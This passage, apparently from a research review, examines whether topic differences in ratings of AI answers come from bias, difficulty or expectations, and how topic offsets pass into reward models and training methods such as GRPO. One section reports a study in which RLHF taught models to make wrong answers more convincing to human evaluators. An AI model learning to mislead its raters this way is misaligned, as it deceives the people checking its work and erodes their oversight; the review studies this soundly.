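Conversations about pets lasted 2.5 turns on average, so by this estimate they raised the rating by about 0.14 points. Three turns on science would have raised it by about 0.08. These differences are small. In a separate experiment, changing only the order of Audrey's questions, so that they became steadily more intimate, lowered the average rating from 3.32 to 3.20.

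The ranking of topics is also uncertain. The estimate for pets was 0.028 points per turn higher than the one for science, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.021 if the two estimates are independent, so the data can't reliably show that customers preferred one topic to the other. All the topics and other variables in the full regression together explained 3.3 per cent of the variation in ratings.

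These figures also don't measure the effect of topic alone. The Michigan team wrote separate scripts for each topic, so the one about pets may just have been better written. Being in a good mood may also have led customers both to stay on a topic longer and to give a higher rating.

The opening question gives a slightly cleaner comparison, because Audrey chose it. Conversations that opened with pets or the weather had the highest average ratings. Once the regression adjusted for its other variables, no opening topic had a statistically significant effect. But it compared each opening with a single reference group, not with the other openings, so it doesn't rule out a real difference between seasons and sports, whose estimates were the furthest apart, at 0.26 points.

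Hong and colleagues then used the ratings to decide what Audrey should talk about. They trained a small neural network to predict a conversation's rating from its sequence of topics:

predicted rating = sum over topic changes of 0.99^(t − i) × r(topic i − 1, topic i)

Here *t* is the number of topic changes, and *r* is the value the network learned for moving from one topic to the next. The factor of 0.99 gives slightly more weight to recent changes. Training minimised the squared error between this sum and the customer's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Audrey usually picked the new topic with the highest *r*, and occasionally picked one at random.

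This is a reward model whose only input is the topic. If customers tended to give higher ratings when the topic was pets, the network would learn that and steer people towards pets. That may be the right behaviour for a program meant to entertain. The team did not have time to test rigorously whether the topic selector improved ratings.

### The same people rating several kinds of conversation

Neither Audrey's ratings nor those of Copilot and ChatGPT compare one person's scores across topics. PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with 21 language models, makes that possible. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through a website for paid research participants. They asked each person to hold six conversations, two of each type:

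| Type | What participants could talk about | Topics that were especially common |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Anything | Popular culture, recipes, travel |
| Values guided | Something important to them | Relationships, job searches, religion |
| Controversy guided | Something people around them would disagree about | Abortion, gender identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict |

Each participant wrote an opening prompt and saw answers from up to four randomly chosen models. They scored every answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants wouldn't try to match their earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model.

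This design removes two of the problems with the Copilot and ChatGPT figures. Participants had to score the opening answers, so it didn't matter whether a topic made them want to click. Because the same people rated all three types, a strict rater lowers the scores of each type equally. Models were also chosen at random, so no type had better models on average.

Kirk and colleagues used the scores mainly to rank models and found that the ranking depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones. Claude 2, a commercial model from Anthropic, showed the opposite pattern. These are differences in how models compare with each other across topics, rather than a topic raising or lowering every model's scores by the same amount.

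Participants may also score answers on some topics higher than on others. To measure this, a researcher could subtract each person's average score for opening answers in controversial conversations from their average for opening answers in unguided ones. The researcher should leave out later answers, because they came only from the model the person liked best and scored higher for that reason. The mean of these differences across participants would estimate how much lower people score controversial conversations, regardless of how harshly each person rates.

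PRISM is large enough to detect a fairly small gap. It includes 1,246 people who each held equal numbers of each type of conversation. If the difference between a person's average scores for two types had a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean difference would have a standard error of about 0.6. A true gap of 3 points on the slider would then be easy to tell from chance. The subject gaps in student ratings, 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale, correspond to 5 to 15 points on the slider.

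A gap in scores between conversation types could reflect differences in the answers rather than how people feel about the topics. Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave significantly lower scores to answers in which a model refused to engage, and somewhat lower scores to answers that began by denying that an AI has opinions. If models respond this way more often to questions about abortion than to questions about recipes, the controversial conversations would score lower even if people felt the same about both topics. Participants also chose their own prompts, so the controversial conversations might include both elections and family quarrels.

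PRISM's three types separate neutral questions from personal and political ones, but they don't separate school subjects such as mathematics and history. To match the student data most closely, a similar study would have each participant ask about several school subjects and score every answer on the same slider.

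## Are topic differences in ratings of AI answers bias, or signs of harder tasks and different expectations?

A topic can get lower ratings than others because the model answers it worse, because raters struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones, or because raters dislike the topic or expect little from an AI on it. Only dislike and low expectations match the bias that critics allege in student ratings. If the model does worse on a topic, the low ratings are accurate. If the answers are hard to check, raters make mistakes even when they have no feelings about the topic.

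### Three causes of the same average

Suppose raters either approve or reject each answer. The share of answers they approve on a topic is:

share approved = a × h + (1 − a) × f

Here *a* is the share of answers that are correct, *h* is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that they approve. The table uses invented figures to show how each cause could lower approval.

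| | Answers that are correct | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison topic | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| The model answers worse | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| Answers are harder to check | 80% | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| Raters dislike the topic | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% |

Approval falls to between 66 and 70 per cent in all three cases, so the average alone doesn't reveal the cause. The other columns do, because raters who can't check answers approve fewer correct ones and more wrong ones, while raters who dislike a topic approve fewer of both. Researchers can fill in those columns only if they know which answers are correct. The Copilot and ChatGPT figures don't include this information, although Copilot's completion rates suggest that worse answers explain much of its gap.

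Answers that are hard to check can also get higher ratings. If raters gave the model the benefit of the doubt and approved 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones, they would approve 86 per cent overall, more than on the comparison topic. So mathematics need not get lower ratings than history, even if its answers are harder to check.

### How well do people judge answers that are hard to check?

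Training a model to please raters can make its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and gave ten engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge each program. The answers and programs came from small models before and after reinforcement learning. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer as correct.

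| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, so its main effect was to make their mistakes more convincing. The evaluators tried just as hard with the trained models, using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the programs than before. The difficulty of checking answers on a topic therefore depends partly on the model that wrote them.

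Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' expertise. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later gave some idea of what difference more time would make. In *Confirmation bias*, they asked non-specialists two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time, but not that its accuracy was 75 per cent.

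In the first experiment, 192 people questioned the model for about seven minutes per question, and 71 per cent of their final answers were correct. In the second, 106 freelancers read a model's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They got 73 or 74 per cent right, depending on whether the model had also suggested what to look up. In both experiments, people would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer. The second experiment also used a newer model, different people and higher pay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

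Online research made people more confident in the model's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people treated support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion. Ten other freelancers who never saw the model's answers got 73 per cent right on average. The best two got 88 and 90 per cent, more than anyone who had seen the model's answers.

Difficulty also varied far more between questions than between subjects. In the second experiment's statistical model, the estimated variation between the four subjects was close to zero. If people gave the correct answer a probability of 77 per cent on an average question, they gave it about 59 per cent on a question one standard deviation harder and 89 per cent on one a standard deviation easier. Four subjects are too few to measure differences between subjects well, and the researchers had chosen all four to be difficult. Still,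 labelling a whole topic as hard to check may hide most of the variation in difficulty.

Knowing a subject may help less than expected. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read a model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, they had more confidence in the right one about 59 to 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time.

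The multiple-choice questions covered ten topics. With answers from GPT-3.5, people who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right scored 60.0 per cent on this measure, and the others scored 57.9 per cent. This difference could easily be due to chance. But self-rated knowledge is a weak measure of expertise, and few participants seemed to have specialist knowledge.

Two studies tested people with relevant skills. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions, lines of code that state conditions the function's output must meet. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching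 videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

These figures suggest that poor checking makes topics look more alike. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time on one topic and 60 per cent on another, raters as accurate as the programmers would approve 72 and 65 per cent of its answers. The 30-point gap in correctness would become a 7-point gap in approval, or a 10-point gap with the error rates from *EduPanel*.

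Poor checking by itself produces a ratings gap between topics only if raters check one topic less well than another. Which topic is rated lower depends partly on how accurate the model is. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, approval depends almost entirely on how readily raters accept correct answers, so wrongly rejecting correct answers would lower a topic's ratings far more than missing errors would raise them.

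Even specialists need help judging answers in advanced mathematics. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), four AI systems attempted ten research problems, and two or three independent referees checked each solution. The solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed results. A rater who checked only the easier steps would probably overrate such a solution.

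A question can be hard to answer but easy to check. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), mostly non-expert participants judged models' answers to addition problems, anagrams, geography and science questions, and requests to reformat or edit information. They reliably caught mistakes only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Unscrambling "ngiotuq" takes some thought, but anyone can check a proposed solution letter by letter.

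Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't distrust the answers enough to offset the models' higher error rate on them. Difficulty alone therefore seems unlikely to make raters reject many more answers. Mathematical answers also vary in how hard they are to check, since a solution to an equation can be easy to verify by substitution while a long proof may take a specialist days.

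### Do expectations and familiarity change ratings?

Raters' general impression of an answer can influence how many mistakes they report. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make an answer more likely to contain false statements. If disliking a topic creates a similar bad impression, asking raters to list errors instead of giving an overall score would not remove the bias.

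Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested the effect of expectations directly. They gave each of 162 people one of six models and a page describing it. A third of the participants read an accurate description, a third read about a stronger model than the one they got, and a third read about a weaker one. They then worked with the model to generate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. These were the average first impressions:

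| Description | Usefulness and ease of use, out of 5 | Intelligence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Weaker than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap narrowed after people had used the model, but it did not close. GPT-5's scores for the quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, not on how it was described.

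The first questionnaire is listed before the description in the paper's account of the procedure, but is treated as coming after it in the rest of the paper. If the account is right, the description can't have caused the initial gap. However, a difference in perceived intelligence as large as the one between the top and bottom groups would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 times, so the account probably contains an error.

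Morabito and colleagues also found that people's impressions improved when the model met their expectations and when they felt more confident working with it, but the quality of the work did not predict the change. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from randomly assigned descriptions, because participants reported both their impressions and whether the model had met their expectations. Anyone who liked the model would tend to answer both questions favourably.

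*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 28 people did a pointing task and sometimes believed that an AI was helping them. They expected to perform better when they believed this, but their ratings afterwards were no different. An experiment that small can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or larger, so expectations may still have had a small lasting effect.

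The two results may also differ because people can see at once whether they have hit a target but have no objective way to check whether an acronym is funny. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, the descriptions affected people's behaviour most on the acronym task. If expectations matter most when quality is hard to see, they would affect ratings most on topics that raters can't check well. However, the acronym task always came last, which might explain the result instead.

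It isn't clear whether expectations would lower ratings of mathematics answers. People who think chatbots are bad at mathematics might rate the answers lower, while people who think of chatbots as calculators might rate them higher. These beliefs can also change quickly. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of participants who believed that all of an AI's results on difficult problems were correct rose from 16 to 36 per cent over three rounds of questions, though only 18 to 32 people answered in each round.

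*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign that people are more forgiving of AI errors when a task is hard. In the study, 577 people used an AI to make diagrams, with error rates of 10, 30 or 50 per cent on easier or harder tasks. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. If ratings work the same way, a model that makes more mistakes on a hard topic will get lower ratings there, even from people who know that the topic is hard. However, the study measured use, and people may keep using a tool they would rate poorly.

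Familiarity with a topic may also affect ratings. In one experiment in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024), people's satisfaction varied with the question and with how familiar they were with its topic, but not with the answer features that the researchers deliberately changed. The analysis considered one factor at a time, so the link with familiarity may exist only because familiar topics had better questions or answers.

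Familiarity with a topic can also improve the answers themselves. *Prompt Your Mind* (Su, Yang and Guo, 2023) had 14 people hold three conversations with a chatbot and score each one from 0 to 100. People who knew a topic wrote more detailed prompts, got more useful answers and gave higher scores. People asking about unfamiliar topics got brief explanations and didn't know what to ask next. The higher scores for familiar topics were therefore at least partly accurate.

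None of these experiments changed people's expectations of an AI in one school subject but not another, or measured their interest in a subject before they rated answers on it. Morabito and colleagues varied the task but not the subject. It therefore remains untested whether disliking mathematics lowers people's ratings of an AI's mathematics answers.

### Which explanations from teaching still apply?

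Some explanations for the gap in student ratings, such as expected grades, don't apply to ratings of AI answers. Others apply only to paid annotators, or only to users who click thumbs up or down.

| Explanation | Paid annotators | Users who click thumbs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected grades | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Compulsory courses | Assigned work on every topic | Mostly free choice of topic |
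| Class size | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Difficulty | Applies | Applies |
| Interest and familiarity | Apply | Apply, and affect who asks |
| Different raters for each topic | Common | Usual |

Companies assign annotators all their topics, so lack of choice alone can't make one topic's ratings lower than another's. But it could lower ratings on topics that don't interest the annotators, as it may have done among the business students at Comillas who had to take mathematics. An annotator who has to read a page of algebra may be less patient with it than a user who asked for it.

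Workload could affect annotators' ratings as well as students'. Just as a student may resent hours of homework, an annotator may resent a proof that takes half an hour to check, especially if the pay is the same as for judging a recipe. An annotator might also check less carefully to save time, which would make the ratings less accurate but not necessarily lower.

Developers can give each topic to specialists, who are better at judging the answers. But if mathematicians are stricter than historians about small mistakes, mathematics answers will get lower ratings even if everyone likes mathematics.

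Users who rate answers with a thumbs up or down mostly choose their own topics, so people who dislike mathematics probably ask about it less often. Their dislike could therefore lower mathematics ratings less than it would if everyone had to rate mathematics answers. But some users ask for help with mathematics only because of homework or a job, and a frustrated student may be quicker to click thumbs down than someone exploring a hobby.

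### How could a study separate the causes?

The same people would score answers of known correctness on several topics. Before seeing any answers, they would say how interested they were in each topic, how much they knew about it, and what share of its questions they expected an AI to get right.

Researchers have already used similar questions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured people's expectations of an AI's accuracy before they got any feedback. People who were more inclined to trust automation expected higher accuracy across task types. *User Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (2025) measured people's ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with their knowledge of several issues and their attitudes to them, such as how effective they thought COVID-19 vaccines were.

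The researchers would write the prompts themselves, so that people who knew a topic couldn't get better answers by asking better questions. Each prompt would have two correct and two wrong answers, checked by experts or programs. The answers would need to be similar in length across topics, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Experts would also rate how clear each answer was, since a correct answer can be badly explained.

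For a random half of the prompts, raters would learn whether each answer was correct before scoring it. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Scores when raters must check for themselves | Scores when raters know what is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers worse | No gap, because every topic has equally good answers | No gap |
| Answers are harder to check | A smaller difference between correct and wrong answers | The difference returns to normal |
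| Raters dislike the topic or expect little | Lower scores for correct and wrong answers | The gap remains, mostly among raters with low interest or expectations |

Giving every topic equally good answers controls for answer quality, just as the missing comparison of the same teacher across subjects would control for teaching quality in student ratings. To test whether expectations cause a gap in ratings, the researchers could also tell a random half of the raters that the AI was especially good at mathematics.

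The number of ratings depends on the smallest topic offset the study needs to detect. If all ratings are independent, each topic needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here *d* is the offset in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting an offset of that size (its power). For an offset of 0.2 standard deviations, *n* is 392. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, this offset is 0.2 points, at the lower end of the subject gaps in student ratings.

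Four answers to one prompt don't provide four independent pieces of evidence about a topic, because an awkward prompt can lower all their ratings. The usual correction is:

ratings needed = n × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of answers per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between ratings of different answers to the same prompt. With *m* = 4 and ρ = 0.26, each topic needs about 700 ratings, spread over 175 prompts. Using more answers per prompt helps little. With *m* = 10, each topic would still need 131 prompts, and the number of ratings would rise to about 1,310. No value of *m* could bring the requirement below 102 prompts per topic.

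If the same people rate every topic, as in PRISM, differences in rater severity no longer affect the comparison, so fewer ratings are needed. If rater severity accounted for 40 per cent of the variation, as it did among the trainee doctors in Florida, about 540 ratings on 135 prompts per topic would be enough.

The study also needs enough raters, because some people dislike mathematics more than others. If the true gap between a person's ratings of two topics varied across people with a standard deviation of 0.5, the study would need at least 49 raters to detect an average gap of 0.2, however many answers each one scored. Testing whether correct and wrong answers are harder to tell apart on one topic requires more data. The study would need about four times as many independent ratings, or 1,570 per topic, to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations in the difference between their scores.

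A smaller version of the study could use public data from Steyvers and colleagues. In their main multiple-choice experiments, 200 people gave about 800 ratings per topic, on up to 70 questions. Assuming the same correlation of 0.26, that would be enough to detect a difference in people's confidence of about 0.27 standard deviations between two topics, after adjusting for which answers were correct. But the participants estimated how likely an answer was to be right, not how much they liked it, and they rated their own knowledge of the topics only at the end.

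## How do topic offsets reach reward models and the models they train?

If raters score every mathematics answer a little too low, a reward model can learn that offset from single ratings, from thumbs up and down, and from comparisons between answers to different prompts. It can't learn the offset from comparisons of two answers to the same prompt, but a reward model trained on those comparisons can still have offsets that didn't come from raters. Whether an offset then changes a chatbot depends mainly on whether the developer compares scores from different prompts.

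### What each kind of label teaches

Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine a topic's offset, because the offset cancels out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The trained reward model still scores mathematics answers at some overall level, but the preference labels didn't set that level.

Single-answer ratings do set it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, show this by splitting the squared error for one prompt into two parts. If the raters' scores *h* have an average of *h̄* and the reward model's scores *r* have an average of *r̄*, then:

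average of (r − h)² = average of [(r − r̄) − (h − h̄)]² + (r̄ − h̄)²

The first part depends only on the differences between answers, and the second only on the two averages. Suppose two mathematics answers have quality 4.2 and 3.6, and raters with an offset of −0.7 give them 3.5 and 2.9. A reward model that returned the true qualities would get the 0.6 difference right but still have an error of 0.7², or 0.49. It can remove that error only by scoring both answers 0.7 lower.

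On a new prompt, the reward model has to rely on what it learned from similar ones. It can therefore learn an offset that all mathematics prompts share and apply it to mathematics prompts it has never seen. It could not do this if offsets varied at random from prompt to prompt.

Topic offsets can reach reward models through thumbs up and down in much the same way. In the earlier example of uneven clicking, 80 per cent of the feedback on writing was positive, compared with 50 per cent for data analysis, although users were equally satisfied with both. A reward model trained on this feedback with cross-entropy would learn log-odds of about 1.39 for writing and 0 for data analysis, a gap caused only by differences in who clicks.

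Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on feedback that users gave without being asked in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. They had a language model judge each user's satisfaction with an answer from the user's next message. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82 per cent expressed no view of the previous answer, 17 per cent were negative and 1 per cent were positive. To get more positive examples, the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. Answers on topics that invite follow-up questions could therefore get better labels than they deserve.

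The final dataset has 186,000 answers labelled on four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). The reward model estimates the probability that an answer is above each of the three lower levels, and its score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities. An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. The levels are the same for every prompt, so answers on a topic that attracts more complaints get lower scores.

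Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that reflected such complaints, about 0.3 per cent of the total. When they trained the smaller of their two models without the corrections, its accuracy on test prompts that called for a refusal fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent. The effect is an interaction, because it changes which of two answers is preferred, but it shows that reactions to one kind of prompt can reach a reward model even when they are rare.

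Topic offsets also enter the labels when raters compare answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argued in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the theory does not require both answers to come from the same prompt. They expected such comparisons to give more accurate labels, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and raters make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In their worked example, doubling the variance in quality raises the share of correct labels from about 67 to 73 per cent.

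That argument treats a rater's bias as random noise that behaves the same way for every prompt. A dislike of mathematics that many raters share isn't random, and it would count against the mathematics answer in every comparison with an essay.

Sun and colleagues also proposed a reward model that doesn't need pairs. It learns to predict, for each answer separately, whether that answer won its comparison. If every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, exactly half the answers on each topic win. Training then pulls each topic's average score towards the same level instead of leaving it unconstrained.

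| Labels | Training method | What happens to a topic offset |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons within a prompt | Bradley–Terry | Training leaves it free |
| Comparisons within a prompt | Predict whether each answer won | Training pulls it towards zero |
| Single ratings | Squared error | Training pulls it towards the raters' offset |
| Thumbs or follow-up messages | Cross-entropy or ordered levels | Training pulls it towards the users' offset |
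| Comparisons across prompts | Bradley–Terry | Training teaches the difference between two topics' offsets |

### Reward models have offsets of their own

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared human ratings with reward scores for the same answers to find out how much of a reward model's offsets comes from raters. They measured the between-prompt share, which is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike in score than answers to different prompts, and 1 if all the answers to each prompt get the same score. An estimate can fall slightly below 0 by chance.

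They used two public datasets from NVIDIA that differ in how raters scored the answers. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), raters scored each answer independently of the others. In its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a much higher score.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
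|---|---|---|
| Answers per prompt | Four, all from one model | Two, always from different sources |
| Ratings per answer | One | At least three |
| Raters | About 200, in the US | About 1,000, in the US |
| Typical prompts | Tasks such as summarising or rewriting a text | Conversations that ChatGPT users had shared |
| Average prompt length | 2,492 characters | 713 characters |
| Between-prompt share of helpfulness ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |

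These shares come from the validation sets, the parts held back for testing. The shares in the much larger training sets are 0.24 and 0.02, so the difference between the datasets isn't due to small samples.

Several features of the collection could explain it. If one model writes all four answers, they tend to be good or bad together, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Two answers from different sources are less likely to be similar in quality. Scoring answers one after the other may also lead raters to exaggerate the contrast, which would hide any offset they had. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that the answers, the raters and the rating procedure all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered.

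Rating errors are an unlikely explanation. HelpSteer has only one rating per answer, so its ratings contain more noise, and noise makes a share look smaller. Correcting for this noise would raise HelpSteer's share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single rating is.

The new procedure also didn't remove every difference between prompts. HelpSteer2's raters scored each answer's complexity too, and those scores had a share of 0.64, almost the same as in HelpSteer. Prompt-level differences remained in complexity but not in helpfulness, perhaps because two answers to a simple question are usually both simple.

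The reward models show large differences between prompts in both datasets. The table's last column gives the results of a selection experiment described below.

| Reward model | Training labels | Share on HelpSteer2 | Share on HelpSteer | Change in selected helpfulness after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3) | Comparisons | 0.53 | 0.56 | −0.333 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Comparisons | 0.45 | 0.65 | −0.264 |
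| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.148 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.128 |
| URM | Ratings | 0.34 | 0.58 | −0.150 |
| DPA | Ratings | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.066 |

On HelpSteer2, the six models have shares of 0.34 to 0.64, while the human share for the same answers is about zero. The models' offsets therefore need not come from raters, although the models also learned from other datasets, whose raters may have had offsets.

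A controlled experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski largely removes that doubt. They trained small reward models on HelpSteer2 alone, starting from a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. Bradley–Terry training on the comparisons gave an average share of 0.54 on HelpSteer2's validation prompts. Training on the ratings with squared error gave 0.33, which is lower, as the theory predicts, but still far above the raters' share of zero. Training to predict 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other, much as Sun and colleagues proposed, gave 0.13. On HelpSteer's prompts, however, that last model had a share of 0.65, so its low share did not carry over to a different kind of prompt.

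When the researchers converted the six reward models' scores to the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale, the averages for different HelpSteer2 prompts had a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points. These differences between prompts explain at least part of the high share. Because a share is a ratio, it can also be high when a reward model barely distinguishes between answers to the same prompt.

Some of the variation in scores comes from features that have little to do with quality. All 17 reward models and AI judges gave lower average scores to answers on the longer half of single-turn prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings for the two halves differed by only 0.05, which could be due to chance.

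The level of the scores also depends on the answers. When the researchers replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", the six models' shares on HelpSteer2 were still 0.44 to 0.59. Answers to the same prompt have a subject and vocabulary in common, so a reward model could recognise a mathematics answer and score it lower without the question.

### Predicting a prompt's average reward

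Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) found in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that the level Bradley–Terry training leaves free can be predicted for a new prompt, which would be impossible if it were arbitrary. They took 1,000 prompts each in coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat, and had five language models answer every prompt 32 times. Three reward models, all trained on comparisons, scored the answers. For each language model, they then fitted a linear formula that predicts a prompt's average reward from its embedding, a list of numbers summarising its text.

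They judged the formula by R², the share of the variation in average reward that it explains on prompts that weren't used to fit it. A negative value means the formula's predictions are worse than using the overall average for every prompt.

| Reward model | All prompts | Within coding | Within mathematics | Within general chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
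| GRM-2B | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

With OpenAssistant's reward model, the formula explains more across all prompts than within most categories. This suggests that the average reward differs between categories, as it would if there were a topic offset. But the average reward also depends on the quality of the answers, and the language models may answer some categories better than others.

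Another experiment in the paper shows that quality alone can make average rewards predictable. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a multiple-choice question and 0 for a wrong one, so nobody's taste could affect it. Predicted rewards were still good enough to choose the right language model for a question, because some questions are harder for some models.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues offer two tentative reasons why comparison-trained reward models have predictable levels. First, the training data contain many prompts with few answers each, so a single scale for all prompts may be easier for a network to learn. Second, some answers, such as refusals, lose comparisons whatever the prompt, which gives different prompts a common reference point. If the second reason is right, a topic on which chatbots often refuse would get a low average even if no rater disliked the topic.

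### Which uses of a score cancel an offset?

When a developer samples several answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, topic offsets don't affect the choice, because all the answers share the same offset. Offsets also cancel when the developer pairs the best and worst answers to each prompt and trains a policy on the pairs. Peng and colleagues tested their reward model this way, and the resulting policy improved on mathematics, instruction following and open-ended writing. Those gains don't show whether the reward model had topic offsets, since the method would have cancelled them.

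Reinforcement learning can cancel an offset too. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one prompt and rewards each for how far it is above or below the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

With an offset of *c*, every score becomes score + *c*, the group average rises by *c*, and the standard deviation stays the same:

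(score + c − group average − c) / group standard deviation = the same advantage

Scores of 2, 3 and 4 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Subtracting 0.7 from all three scores gives exactly the same advantages.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels one kind of topic interaction. If a hard-to-judge topic shrinks all the gaps between scores to a third, the standard deviation shrinks to a third too, and the advantages don't change. But the division would also magnify any random errors in that topic's scores threefold.

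GRPO cancels a constant difference in reward between prompts, but not a preference for one kind of answer. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. They note that a reward model might prefer friendly answers for prompts that mention one group and plain lists for prompts that mention another. GRPO would then teach the policy to answer the two prompts differently. The same would happen if a reward model favoured different styles in mathematics and history.

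Without a per-prompt baseline, an offset still doesn't change the average direction of training. The simplest method multiplies each sampled answer's score by the direction that makes the answer more likely, which is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, π. Averaged over all possible answers, the offset contributes:

c × sum of π × gradient of log π = c × gradient of (sum of π) = c × gradient of 1 = 0

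Making one answer more likely makes the others less likely, so the pushes from an offset cancel out on average, but they still add noise. Suppose a policy chooses between a good answer that scores 1 and a bad one that scores 0, each half the time. In suitable units, sampling the good answer pushes the policy 0.5 towards the good answer, and sampling the bad one pushes it 0. If an offset of −5 is added to both scores, the pushes become −2 and +2.5. The average push is 0.25 in both cases, but the typical distance from that average rises from 0.25 to 2.25. Training would then need about 81 times as many samples to average out the noise equally well.

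Subtracting the average score of a mixed batch of prompts wouldn't solve this problem, because mathematics answers would still consistently score below the batch average. Many methods instead use a second network that predicts each prompt's expected score. Once that network has learned the offset, subtracting its prediction removes the extra noise. As with pairwise comparisons, all of this assumes that the prompt determines the topic.

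Developers can't rely on topic offsets cancelling out when they apply one cut-off to scores from different prompts. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a developer keeps answers above a cut-off that 30 per cent pass. An offset of −0.15 standard deviations would reduce a topic's pass rate to about 25 per cent, and an offset of −0.5 would reduce it to about 15 per cent.

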